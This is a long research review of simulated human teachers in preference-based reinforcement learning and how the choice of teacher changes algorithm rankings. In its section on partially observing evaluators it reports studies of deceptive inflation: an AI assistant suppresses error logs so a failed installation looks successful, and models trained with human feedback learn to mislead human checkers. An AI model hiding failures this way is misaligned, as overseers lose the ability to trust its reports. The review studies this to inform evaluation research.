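The people in these studies judged what the agent had already done. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) found that people also use rewards to steer what the agent does next. They had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake in a video game. The players could communicate with Sophie only by sending messages between −1 and 1, which the instructions described as feedback. They could attach a message to a particular object by clicking on it.

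Fifteen of the 18 players rewarded the bowl or the baking tray while it was still empty on the shelf. An empty bowl on the shelf is not progress on the task, so the researchers interpret these rewards as guidance to use the bowl next. For eight players, fewer than half of the rewards given to specific objects were about the last object Sophie had used. The learning algorithm could not interpret rewards as guidance and treated them all as feedback on what had just happened.

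On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive, close to the 66% that Bignold and colleagues found among students in their Mountain Car trial. Most players already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, when Sophie still performed badly, so her improvement does not fully explain the preference. Some players thought she would learn better from praise. Others may have given up on negative rewards because she did not visibly react to them.

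Players also gave more rewards per action over the first three quarters of the session, although the researchers had expected them to lose interest. In interviews, players explained that they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. MacGlashan and colleagues cite other studies in which trainers gave less feedback as the agent learned, so it is not safe to build either trend into a simulated teacher. The Sophie study was small, and a software fault cut four sessions short, leaving only 13 people for some analyses.

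In a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the agent so that people could guide it as well as reward it. A second study with people found significant improvements on several measures of learning. A simulated teacher that only comments on past actions could not have revealed this benefit, because it gives no guidance.

### The case for personal, contextual and dynamic models

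Lindner and El-Assady argue that realistic models of human feedback have to be personal, contextual and dynamic. Personal models would account for differences in character and knowledge, since an expert might be able to demonstrate a task that a novice can only judge. Contextual models would reflect the setting. For example, a doctor may check an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. Dynamic models would change during the interaction, as people learn how the agent works or become tired.

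They call B-Pref a promising step but object that none of its irrationalities is based on the literature on cognitive biases and that it does not use human data. The Myopic teacher, for example, favours only the end of a clip, whereas the peak-end rule from psychology holds that people also give extra weight to the most intense moment. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) applies that rule to people who step in to correct a robot. It assumes that the robot's behaviour seems to improve up to some peak and then worsen until the person intervenes, and estimates the time of the peak from the corrections.

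Researchers still use the B-Pref teachers, sometimes in forms even less like the behaviour they were meant to imitate. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts them to data in which each label concerns a single clip. Since there is no pair to reject, its version of Skip removes labels at random, regardless of the clip's quality.

Recent work on language models supports parts of Lindner and El-Assady's argument. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that annotators' inconsistency in two datasets was systematic and leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Noise spread equally over all annotators would not produce this pattern. The evidence for dynamic effects is weaker. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference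 Data* (2026) argues that shifts in a rater's state can distort labels, but presents this only as a plausible and testable claim.

### The cost of a more elaborate teacher

Lindner and El-Assady concede that more realistic human models will probably make reinforcement learning harder. If feedback about rewards is biased, it isn't clear how an agent can learn a good policy. They list 18 research questions but do not offer a model to replace the ones they criticise.

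A more elaborate simulated teacher can also be less informative than a simple one. In the cliff example, a preference for either road is consistent with some belief about the car's skill. An experimenter who is free to choose that belief can account for almost any answer, so we learn nothing about people from the extra detail until someone measures what they believe. Every additional setting also gives researchers another chance to pick, perhaps by accident, the teacher that suits their algorithm.

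Basing the errors on psychology does not remove this problem, because the experimenters still choose how often the errors occur. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses questions designed to trigger known biases. One is the Linda problem, which describes a politically active woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, although it can't be more probable than the first. The researchers constructed their training labels instead of collecting them from people. The biased answer usually won by three to one, though they also tried ratios from one to one up to five to one.

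Their remedy is to vary the rationality constant from one comparison to the next. A language model estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the learner uses

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. A low β makes the learner rely less on a suspicious label. The same trick would not produce a realistic biased teacher, because even at β = 0 the teacher picks the wrong answer only half the time, while most people get the Linda problem wrong. To simulate such people, the experimenter has to change what the teacher values or reverse its answers on particular questions.

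Some differences between real teachers and the standard simulated one may also have little effect on the final agent. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people often gave different ratings to behaviours with similar returns, while the simulated raters did not. Yet the paper's method performed only slightly differently when trained on human ratings instead of simulated ones. For that method and those tasks, a simple, unrealistic simulated rater was still a fairly good guide to performance with human ratings.

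### What researchers can simulate now

Fitting the simulated teacher to human labels is one way to limit untested assumptions. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) takes its simulated choices from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. This simulator is much larger than the language models it teaches, so its preferences should be too complex for them to copy easily. Its scores come partly from human judgments, but the Bradley-Terry model still turns those scores into choices. Such a teacher can reproduce a preference that many people share, but not a tendency to answer differently after seeing the agent fail.

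*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) fits a separate reward model to each person's live feedback and then combines the models by voting. It does this to train an agent, but researchers could also use the individual models as a set of simulated teachers with different preferences. The other departures require different data:

| Departure | What a program can do now | Human data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Compute V* on small tasks, or estimate it with an expert policy | Choices between segments with equal reward but different regret |
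| Beliefs about the agent | Replace the optimal policy with a weaker one | Labellers' estimates of the agent's ability, collected with their choices |
| Dependence on current behaviour | Compare each action with the agent's present policy and with the target | Ratings of the same action after people have seen agents of different skill |
| Guidance | Reward a useful object or action before the agent uses it | Records of whether each reward refers to the past or the future |
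| Personal differences | Fit one teacher per person | Many labels per person, with some pairs shared by everyone |
| Effects of wording | Fit a different choice rule for each question | The same pairs, with the wording assigned at random |
| Fatigue and learning | Let error rates or thresholds change over time | Repeated pairs at different points in a session |

Regret is the easiest of these to add, because Knox and colleagues have released their human preferences and the code for their experiments. But those preferences come from one grid game whose rewards people had learned in advance, so a simulated teacher fitted to them would need new data to represent people judging videos of a robot. Fatigue is the hardest to add realistically. A programmer can easily make a simulated teacher err more often after an hour, but the studies described here don't report measurements of how people's error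 rates rise as they tire.

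## How the choice of teacher changes scores and rankings

A more realistic teacher is only worth building if it changes an experiment's conclusions. If every algorithm's score drops by a fifth under the new teacher, someone choosing between them would still pick the same one. The same algorithm has scored highest under both teachers in some experiments, but in others the highest scorer changed, so the choice of teacher decided the result.

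### PEBBLE and PrefPPO under six teachers

Lee and colleagues ran two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, with each of the B-Pref teachers. PrefPPO, their update of Christiano and colleagues' method, trains the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from the current policy's experience and then discards that data. PEBBLE uses SAC, which stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly. The stored rewards come from earlier versions of the reward model, so PEBBLE recalculates them whenever the model changes. PEBBLE also begins with a period of exploration without feedback, because a teacher can't convey much by comparing two clips of a robot moving at random. Lee and colleagues gave PrefPPO the same exploration period and the same rule for choosing which pairs to ask about, so the comparison is mostly between the two algorithms' ways of training the policy.

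The algorithms were compared on four tasks: a two-legged robot walking (Walker), a four-legged robot walking (Quadruped), a robot arm pressing a button, and a robot arm sweeping an object into a target. Each algorithm ran ten times with each teacher on each task. The score was the interquartile mean of the normalised return, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest, so that one outlier can't determine the result. The robot arm tasks used the success rate instead of the return.

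PEBBLE and PrefPPO both did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers. They often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, which sometimes prefer the worse clip. PEBBLE still beat PrefPPO on most tasks, with large gains on the robot arms, so the teacher changed the scores more than the ranking. But comparing two algorithms is a weak test of whether rankings hold in general, especially when both fit their reward models in the same way and neither has any defence against wrong labels, so errors could hurt both.

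On Quadruped, the hardest of the walking tasks, the Equal and Skip teachers led to higher scores than Oracle. A plausible reason is that Oracle always picks a winner, even when two clips are almost equally good, so the reward model has to fit differences that hardly matter. When a teacher labels the clips as tied, the model instead learns that their total rewards should be similar. An algorithm's score with an error-free teacher is therefore not an upper limit on its score with other teachers.

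Mistake and Stoc also harm training in different ways. As *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out, Mistake produces labels that no reward function can explain, because it reverses even easy comparisons. If the reward model already gives the better clip a 99.9% chance of being preferred, a reversed label adds 6.9 to the loss, ten times as much as any label on a pair that the model considers even. Training then shrinks a correct reward difference. Stoc would almost never reverse the label on such a pair.

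Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing, a common remedy for wrong labels that replaces 1 with 0.95 and 0 with 0.05. This allows for some labels being wrong but doesn't identify which ones. It barely helped with the Mistake teacher on Walker.

Lee and colleagues also used the benchmark to compare ways of choosing queries. On Quadruped, PEBBLE did best with pairs for which its reward models gave conflicting predictions, or for which a single model's prediction was close to even. Choosing pairs to cover as many different situations as possible was no better than choosing at random. With the Equal teacher, the uncertain pairs produced more ties, and so fewer clear preferences, but still led to higher returns. The advantage of choosing pairs with conflicting predictions is not general, since Christiano and colleagues had found that it made results worse on some of their tasks. Lee and colleagues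 also tested whether to ask more questions early or late in training and found no big gain from either on most tasks, but only with the oracle teacher.

### RIME, a method built to filter uniform noise

The poor scores with the Mistake teacher prompted other researchers to look for algorithms that tolerate wrong labels. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) designed RIME, which builds on PEBBLE and tries to detect wrong labels during training. They started with the Mistake teacher because it had proved so damaging, and reasoned that a solution to a hard case should also work in easier ones.

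RIME measures how much each label surprises the reward model. For a clear preference, the measure (the Kullback-Leibler divergence between label and prediction) is simply

$$D = -\ln P(\text{the labelled answer})$$

where P is the probability that the reward model gives to the answer in the label. The method keeps labels with a low D and reverses those with a very high D, on the assumption that the teacher got them wrong. It leaves out any that fall in between.

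The lower cutoff comes from a short argument. Suppose the reward model's loss on every correct label is at most ρ. It then gives the correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − e^(−ρ) for the wrong one. A wrong label must therefore have

$$D \geq -\ln(1 - e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln \rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

If ρ is 0.1, the model gives every correct label a probability of at least 90%, and a wrong label has a D of at least 2.35. In practice, Cheng and colleagues calculate ρ from the labels that RIME accepted as correct in the previous update. Because the agent keeps reaching new situations where even correct labels have a high D, they also add some tolerance, which shrinks during training.

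The argument depends on the model being confident and right about every correctly labelled pair. That can't hold for two clips with nearly the same reward. The model should give each clip about a 50% chance of being preferred, so D is about 0.69 whether the label is right or wrong. RIME is good at catching errors on obvious pairs, and uniform noise produces many such errors.

A filter like this can also reinforce its own mistakes, since a bad reward model will cause it to accept wrong labels. RIME therefore trains its reward model during the exploration period, before any labels arrive, to predict the bonus the agent earns for reaching unfamiliar states. On six robot tasks with uniformly reversed labels, Cheng and colleagues found that RIME did significantly better than existing methods.

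### Errors that depend on the clips

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on errors that are not uniform. Their teacher starts with the oracle's answer and reverses it with a probability N that depends on the two clips:

$$P(A \succ B) = P_o(A \succ B)\,\big(1 - N(A,B)\big) + P_o(B \succ A)\,N(A,B)$$

P_o is the oracle's probability of each answer, so it is 1 or 0. This is the formula for SimTeacher's random flips with the constant ε replaced by a function. The errors are uniform noise if N is the same for every pair, and feature-dependent noise if N depends on what the clips look like.

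| Variant | Pairs whose labels it tends to reverse |
|---|---|
| Distance | Clips with similar recorded states and actions |
| VAE | Clips that look similar after a neural network has compressed each one into a short code |
| Magnitude | Clips that differ greatly in one feature, such as the force on the robot's joints |
| Margin | Clips to which the learner's own reward model gives nearly equal totals |
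| Hybrid | Clips that score highly on a weighted mix of margin and one of the other criteria |
| Adversarial | Clips on which the reward model already leans towards the wrong answer |

The first two variants represent people who confuse similar clips. One version of the rule is

$$N(A,B) = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{1}{\lVert A - B \rVert^2}\right)$$

where ‖A − B‖ is the distance between the two recordings. At a distance of 5 the teacher errs 4% of the time, and at a distance of 2 it errs 25% of the time. At a distance of 1 or less it is always wrong. This is an odd model of confusion, because a person who can't tell two clips apart would guess and be right about half the time. Margin noise has the same problem, since it reverses every label below its cutoff. It also depends on the learner's reward model, which a human teacher can't see. Margin and adversarial noise are better understood as stress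 tests than as models of people.

The magnitude rule has a different problem. Li and colleagues require N to be the same whichever clip comes first, but their formula for magnitude noise doesn't satisfy this. If one clip's average force exceeds the other's by 2 units, the formula reverses the label 75% of the time when the more forceful clip comes first and 25% of the time when it comes second. Anyone reproducing this teacher would first have to decide which behaviour they want.

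### The same error rate with different results

Li and colleagues injected errors into 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels and trained RIME five times under each condition. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation for three of their tasks. HalfCheetah is a simulated running robot, and Button Press is one of the robot-arm tasks from B-Pref.

| Type of error | HalfCheetah, 40% wrong | Walker, 30% wrong | Button Press, 40% wrong |
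|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 309 ± 102 | 363 ± 177 | 1,238 ± 934 |
| Distance | 270 ± 161 | 517 ± 228 | 548 ± 344 |
| VAE | 212 ± 107 | 663 ± 173 | not tested |
| Magnitude | 114 ± 68 | 625 ± 94 | 2,907 ± 704 |
| Margin | 2 ± 5 | 498 ± 130 | 68 ± 9 |
| Distance hybrid | 0.04 ± 0.08 | 369 ± 169 | 362 ± 190 |
| VAE hybrid | 251 ± 150 | 267 ± 144 | not tested |
| Magnitude hybrid | 79 ± 73 | 338 ± 201 | not tested |
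| Adversarial | 26 ± 36 | 550 ± 157 | 398 ± 612 |

On HalfCheetah, every kind of structured error was harder than uniform noise, and the distance hybrid stopped the agent from learning. On Walker, six of the eight kinds were easier than uniform noise. On Button Press, the return ranged from 68 to 2,907 across teachers that were wrong equally often. Over the three walking and running tasks and all four error rates, structured errors gave RIME a lower mean return than uniform noise in 65 of 96 comparisons.

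Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why some structured errors are easier than uniform noise. Similar clips usually earn similar rewards, so preferring the wrong one does little harm to the reward model. Magnitude errors all involve clips with unusually large forces, and RIME may learn to recognise them. Neither reason explains the result on HalfCheetah, where magnitude noise at 40% cut the return to about a third of its level under uniform noise. Even the adversarial errors, which the researchers designed to get past RIME's filter, were easier than uniform noise on Walker at every error rate.

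Five runs per condition are few for results that vary this much. On Walker, the gap between VAE and uniform noise is about 2.7 standard errors, and a few gaps of that size would appear by chance among 96 comparisons. The collapse on HalfCheetah is much more convincing, with a gap of nearly seven standard errors. The magnitude hybrid also had an advantage as an opponent, because Li and colleagues searched for the best mixing weight for each task and error rate, and uniform noise has nothing comparable to tune. The paper's tables are more reliable than its text, which sometimes calls a type of noise "better" when the agent did worse.

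### How RIME compares with methods that have no filter

Li and colleagues repeated the experiments with PEBBLE and two algorithms based on it, SURF and RUNE. SURF supplements a small set of labels with pairs labelled by its own reward model. RUNE gives the agent a bonus for exploring behaviour to which its reward models assign different rewards. None of the three algorithms is designed to detect wrong labels. The next table shows their results on HalfCheetah when 40% of the labels were wrong.

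| Method | Uniform | Distance hybrid | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIME | 309 ± 102 | 0.04 ± 0.08 | 2 ± 5 |
| RUNE | 296 ± 70 | 240 ± 169 | 211 ± 109 |
| PEBBLE | 234 ± 145 | 280 ± 206 | 188 ± 158 |
| SURF | 71 ± 87 | 73 ± 95 | 171 ± 101 |

RIME has the highest mean under uniform noise and the lowest under the other two teachers. Its lead over RUNE under uniform noise is too small to be meaningful, but its drop under the other teachers is large enough to matter. PEBBLE, which RIME was meant to improve on, scored about as well with the distance hybrid as with uniform noise. RIME's filter probably kept wrong labels on close pairs, then used the resulting reward model to assess the remaining labels and discarded or reversed correct ones, though the experiments don't show this directly.

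The type of error can also change the gap between algorithms at low error rates. With 10% uniform noise on Quadruped, RIME earned 575 and PEBBLE 268, so a researcher would conclude that filtering more than doubles the return. With the same rate of distance-hybrid errors, RIME earned 326 and PEBBLE 308.

Li and colleagues write that RIME was not consistently the best method in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. Their tables of final returns give lower figures. Across uniform noise and seven structured variants, each at four error rates, another method had a higher mean return than RIME in 26 of 32 cases (81%) on HalfCheetah, 16 (50%) on Walker and 9 (28%) on Quadruped. They don't explain how they calculated the higher figures. By either count, RIME's advantage depends heavily on the task and the type of error. SURF often did worst, perhaps because it copies the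 errors in its reward model into new labels, while RUNE tended to be the most stable.

### A vision-language model as the teacher

The researchers wrote the rules that produced all of these errors. To study errors that nobody designed, Li and colleagues replaced the scripted teacher with a Qwen2.5-VL model, a language model that also accepts images. The model received two images, described them, and then chose the one closer to the goal. The program left out any pair for which the model's answer was uncertain.

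One task was CartPole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, gave the wrong answer on 45.8% of pairs, barely better than flipping a coin. The agent still finished with a return of −201 (closer to zero is better), compared with −2,237 under uniform noise at the same error rate.

The difference arises because most of the errors were on pairs of nearly identical images, such as one with the pole leaning slightly left and another with it leaning slightly right at almost the same angle. If 90% of the pairs were nearly identical, and the teacher guessed on those but labeled the rest correctly, it would be wrong 45% of the time overall. But every label from which the agent could learn something important would be correct. Uniform noise at the same rate would also reverse 45% of those important labels.

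The larger models show the opposite pattern, with lower returns than uniform noise at the same error rate. The 32-billion-parameter model was wrong on 7% of pairs and led to a return of −158, compared with −22 for uniform noise. The 72-billion-parameter model was wrong on 0.8% and led to a return of −46, compared with −23. Each result comes from a single run, so these may be flukes, but they could also mean that the errors that remain in a good teacher are the more harmful ones. Because the smallest model's agent learned faster, Li and colleagues suggest that this model gave more effective feedback, but its agent also had the worst final return of the three.

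In the other task, a robot arm had to move a football into a goal. The models were wrong on 30% to 46% of pairs, and no agent solved the task with either kind of error. Some mistakes were again on similar images, but others missed something important. In one image, the ball was already in the goal, but the model described it as out of view. A teacher that overlooks success will do so whenever the ball is hard to see, and the agent most needs correct feedback on images that show success.

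### Three algorithms that learn from praise and criticism

Teachers can also differ in what their feedback means, even if they never make a mistake. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with simulated trainers who rated each action of an agent on a small grid. The agent had to reach a goal at the other end of the bottom row without crossing the forbidden cells in between. They compared three algorithms:

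- Q-learning, a standard algorithm, treats feedback as reward and tries to maximise its long-run total.
- TAMER learns to predict the feedback for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, without looking further ahead.
- COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which they developed, treats feedback as the advantage of an action over the agent's current policy and makes praised actions more likely.

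| Simulated feedback | What the trainer gives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task | +5 at the goal, −1 on a forbidden cell, otherwise 0 | Q-learning was best; TAMER could fail to learn and COACH did poorly |
| Action | The same, plus +1 for each correct step | TAMER was slightly ahead of COACH; Q-learning failed |
| Improvement | The action's advantage over the agent's current policy | COACH was best; many runs of TAMER and some of Q-learning never recovered |

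Each algorithm outperformed the others when it received the kind of feedback it was designed for. Q-learning failed badly with action feedback, a type it was not built to handle. The agent earns +1 for a step towards the goal and 0 for a step back, after which it can earn another +1 by repeating the correct step. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, repeating this forever yields total discounted feedback of about 50, compared with about 5 for finishing the task. An agent that maximises total feedback should therefore avoid the goal, even though the trainer praised only correct steps.

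MacGlashan and colleagues plotted the median number of steps to the goal over 99 runs, which could hide some failures. With improvement feedback, TAMER's median came close to COACH's after about ten episodes, but 29% of TAMER's runs never reached the goal in 100 episodes. COACH's poor result with task feedback depended on a setting that stopped praise from affecting earlier decisions. When the researchers changed that setting, COACH learned reasonable behaviour, though more slowly than Q-learning.

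A similar experiment produced a different ranking. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) compared Q-learning and TAMER with E-COACH, a version of COACH that gives less weight to feedback later in an episode. The trainers gave one of three kinds of feedback: the task's reward for each step, a 1 or 0 for whether the action was correct, or the action's advantage. On a ten-by-ten grid, E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three. TAMER failed with task rewards and struggled with advantages.

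Q-learning's success with right-or-wrong feedback is surprising after its failure in the earlier experiment. Shah and colleagues argue that an agent which always does the right thing collects a 1 at every step, so any wrong action can only lower the total. This is true if the feedback never ends. If the episode ends at the goal, the agent stops collecting points when it arrives, so it can earn more by stepping back and forth than by reaching the goal. The two experiments also used different grids, feedback values and scores, so it isn't clear which difference changed the result. Knowing only that a teacher gives feedback on whether each action was correct is evidently not enough to predict which algorithm will do well.

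E-COACH is another way to deal with uncertainty about the teacher. Shah and colleagues proved that it converges with all three kinds of feedback, so an experimenter doesn't have to know which one a trainer will use. But the proof assumes that the trainer consistently gives one of the three, and people's ratings of the virtual dog did not fully fit any of them.

### What makes a ranking fragile

PEBBLE mostly kept its lead over PrefPPO when the teacher changed, but RIME often lost its lead over PEBBLE. PEBBLE's advantage comes from reusing experience, which should help whatever the labels are like. RIME's filter relies on wrong labels being surprising. The more closely a method's central assumption matches the rule that generates the simulated errors, the less we can infer from its success about how it would perform with other teachers.

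The remedy that Li and colleagues propose has the same weakness. They gave RIME the type of error to expect and had it give less weight to the suspicious pairs or ignore them. On Walker with similarity errors, RIME did consistently better when it was also given the error rate. At error rates of 30% and 40%, even discarding half the labels without knowing the true rate helped. This information is useful, but anyone collecting labels from people would first have to find out where those people make errors.

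The same teacher can have different error rates with different algorithms, because the algorithms query different pairs. Stoc errs mostly on close comparisons, so an algorithm that selects them will receive many more wrong labels from it than one that picks pairs at random. If the experimenter instead reverses a fixed 10% of labels, both algorithms receive the same share of errors, even though one selects harder comparisons. The two designs could therefore rank the algorithms differently, even if both teachers were wrong 10% of the time on randomly chosen pairs.

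## Why success with a rational teacher may not carry over to people

RIME's filter failed when the label errors no longer fit its assumption about them. The same can happen to any algorithm that learns from people, because each assumes a rule linking what a person wants to what they do. In many simulated tests, the teacher follows exactly that rule.

### Fitting data from one's own assumption

Suppose the teacher chooses by the Bradley-Terry model with a hidden reward R, and the learner fits a reward R̂ with the same model. With unlimited labels on every pair, the learner knows the probability of each answer and can work backwards:

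$$\hat R(A) - \hat R(B) = \ln \frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)} = \beta\,\big(R(A) - R(B)\big)$$

With enough labels and a flexible enough reward model, the learned reward totals match the true ones apart from a positive multiplier and a constant, neither of which changes which behaviour is best. Success in learning the reward therefore follows mathematically from the formula that generates the simulated teacher's choices. The experiment can still measure how many labels the algorithm needs and whether the agent can make good use of the learned reward, but it can't test whether people choose by that formula.

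If the teacher applies the formula to some other quantity, such as regret or how impressive a clip looks, then by the same algebra the learner recovers that quantity instead of the reward. The model fits the labels just as well as before, so the experimenter can't detect the error from the training data.

Researchers who reconstruct objects from scattered waves call this kind of test an "inverse crime". Wirgin (2018), in *The inverse crime*, defines it as using the same theoretical model to produce synthetic data and to work backwards from it. The usual precaution is to produce the test data in a different way. For example, *AdjointFlow* (2026) trains a seismic imaging method on data from one numerical solver and also tests it on data from a cruder one. *Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020) warns that changing the resolution is not enough, and that the noise should also depart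 from the usual assumptions. Similarly, changing a simulated teacher's random seed or β does not avoid the inverse crime.

Wirgin also defends the practice, with examples such as locating a flat mirror from a reflected wave. Even with a perfect model, infinitely many positions fit a single measurement, so finding the right one requires a second measurement at another frequency. A test under ideal conditions can therefore expose a method that would fail under any conditions. Likewise, an algorithm that fails with a rational teacher has a real problem, but one that succeeds still needs further testing.

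### The same error rate, spread evenly or concentrated

In a hypothetical example, people compare a robot's attempts to clear tables. The comparisons come in five equally common kinds: fast versus slow, quiet versus noisy, gentle versus rough, finished versus unfinished, and a clean table versus one where the robot has hidden the rubbish behind a box. Overall, 20% of the labels are wrong.

If the errors are spread evenly, the annotators answer each kind of comparison correctly 80% of the time. A small sample will sometimes mislead a learner that follows the majority, but more data fixes this. If all the errors fall on the last kind, the annotators always prefer the hidden rubbish, and more data reinforces the learner's mistake.

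| | Spread evenly | Concentrated on one kind |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that all five majorities are right, with 5 labels of each kind | 74% | 0% |
| The same, with 25 labels of each kind | 99.8% | 0% |
| Final agreement with new labels from the same people | 80% | 100% |

The last row shows that checking a reward model only against more labels from the same source can be misleading. The model that learned to hide rubbish gets a perfect score, while the one that learned the right order on all five kinds gets 80%.

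The Bradley-Terry model would also make more confident predictions in the harmful case, where the errors are concentrated in one kind of comparison. When errors are spread evenly, the model fits a reward difference of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the right direction for every kind. When they are concentrated, all the labels for a given kind are the same, so the fitted differences keep growing as training continues, including the one in the wrong direction.

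The errors don't have to be this extreme. If people are wrong on 60% of the hidden-rubbish comparisons and 10% of the others, the average is still 20% and the majority still favours hiding the rubbish. What matters is whether the error rate on any kind of comparison exceeds one half. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved the general version. If the chance of a flipped label depends only on the example and is always below one half, the classifier that is best for the corrupted labels is also best for the clean ones. A classifier that falls short of the best on corrupted labels may fall further short on clean ones, by a factor of up to

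$$\frac{1}{1 - 2\rho_{\max}}$$

where ρ_max is the highest error rate on any example. The factor is 1.7 for a rate of 20% and 10 for a rate of 45%. The theorem also requires a model flexible enough to treat each kind of example separately. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, show that without clean examples or strong assumptions about the errors, some error remains however many noisy labels the learner has. A limit of one half is an assumption of this sort, and nobody can verify it from the noisy labels alone.

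Experiments on language models show both patterns. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped labels at random in a dataset of human preferences. The average gap between the rewards of the better and worse answers halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for a small reward model, and when 33% were wrong for a larger one. Accuracy did not track the gap. This is roughly what the table-clearing example predicts for evenly spread errors, which shrink the differences before they change the order. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs of answers that isolated features known to bias them. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of the tests, which is far too often for the errors to be occasional slips.

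Even a slight bias can matter on close pairs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives an illustration in which a shift in the raters moves the preference on an even pair from 50% to 53%. The reward model learns this as a reward difference of 0.12, which policy training can then amplify.

### A rational evaluator who sees only part of what happened

Even rational people can make concentrated errors. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study comparisons by an evaluator who reasons well but can't see everything the agent did. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened based on what they saw, then chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, using the return they expect instead of the true return.

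In their main example, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver and then another package, CUDA, and the evaluator reads the log. The assistant can add a short piece of code that suppresses error messages. Suppose the driver is worth 1 point and a failed CUDA installation costs 5. If the log shows the error, the evaluator values the attempt at 1 − 5 = −4. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator might think there is a 90% chance that the assistant never tried to install it and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, which gives an expected return of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5. With the rationality parameter β set to 1, the evaluator prefers the log without the error 99% of the time, although the installation failed in both cases. Raising β makes the evaluator more rational in the model's sense, but also makes them choose this log even more often.

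A learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything will learn how good each behaviour looks to the evaluator. It can end up with a policy that looks best but isn't truly optimal. Lang and colleagues proved that such a policy must have at least one of two faults when compared with a truly optimal policy that doesn't look best. One is deceptive inflation, where the policy looks better and the evaluator overestimates it more. The other is overjustification, where the evaluator underestimates the policy less but its true return is lower. For example, a successful installation of NumPy leaves no message by default, so if the evaluator is too sceptical of silence, an AI assistant learns to produce long logs that the evaluator would rather not read. The proof assumes that each state always looks the same to the evaluator and that the learner has unlimited comparisons.

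Lang and colleagues also tested a learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs. Across four versions of these installation tasks, all with simulated evaluators, the standard learner never found the best policy, while the informed learner found it in three. No learner can remove the cause of the remaining failure, which is that a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The evaluator's choices therefore reveal only an average value for the two cases. Lang and colleagues proved that when there is no such ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

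An ordinary oracle teacher scores behaviour by its true reward, so testing with one would miss the problem of behaviour that looks better than it is. Researchers could test for this problem by making the teacher estimate the reward from a camera image or a log. They could also limit what the teacher knows about the future. *RLHS* (2025) studies people who rate an AI system's answer before they have experienced its consequences, which can produce a similar gap between appearance and value.

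The evidence from people is weaker than the theory. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to check answers about a long text. After training with human feedback, the model got no better at the task, but evaluators accepted 65% of a set of its wrong answers, up from 41% before training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs that may explain much of this result. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute the general point that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

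### Irrational behaviour that reveals more

Much of the theory about wrong human models concerns demonstrations rather than comparisons. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner watches a person perform the task and infers the reward from the person's actions. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that an irrational demonstrator can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, so results with a rational demonstrator do not set an upper limit on what people can teach.

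They start with the standard equation for planning, which defines the value of a state as

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

Changing one part of a rational planner at a time produces different irrational planners. Replacing the maximum with a noisy choice gives Boltzmann rationality, the counterpart for actions of the Bradley-Terry model. Distorting the probabilities P models optimists and people who overestimate their control over chance. Other changes model people who dislike losses, remember only the best moment, or care too little about the future.

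One test takes place on a five-by-five grid of ice with holes and two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time, and falling into a hole costs 10 points. In one layout, the larger reward is worth 4 and the smaller one either 1 or 0. A rational planner goes around a hole to the larger reward in both cases, so a learner watching it can't tell what the smaller one is worth. A planner that looks only five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward if it is worth 1, but not if it is worth 0. A learner that knows this planner is short-sighted can tell the two cases apart.

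In a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions, the learner also learned more from a short-sighted driver than from a better planner. A learner that has learned nothing would have a log loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.386. After watching a driver that planned seven steps ahead, the learner had a loss of 1.383. With a driver that planned three steps ahead, the loss was 0.690, about what it would be if the learner had narrowed the four possibilities down to two. The short-sighted driver swerved off the road to overtake if its reward function put enough weight on speed, while the better planner merged in much the same way whatever its reward function.

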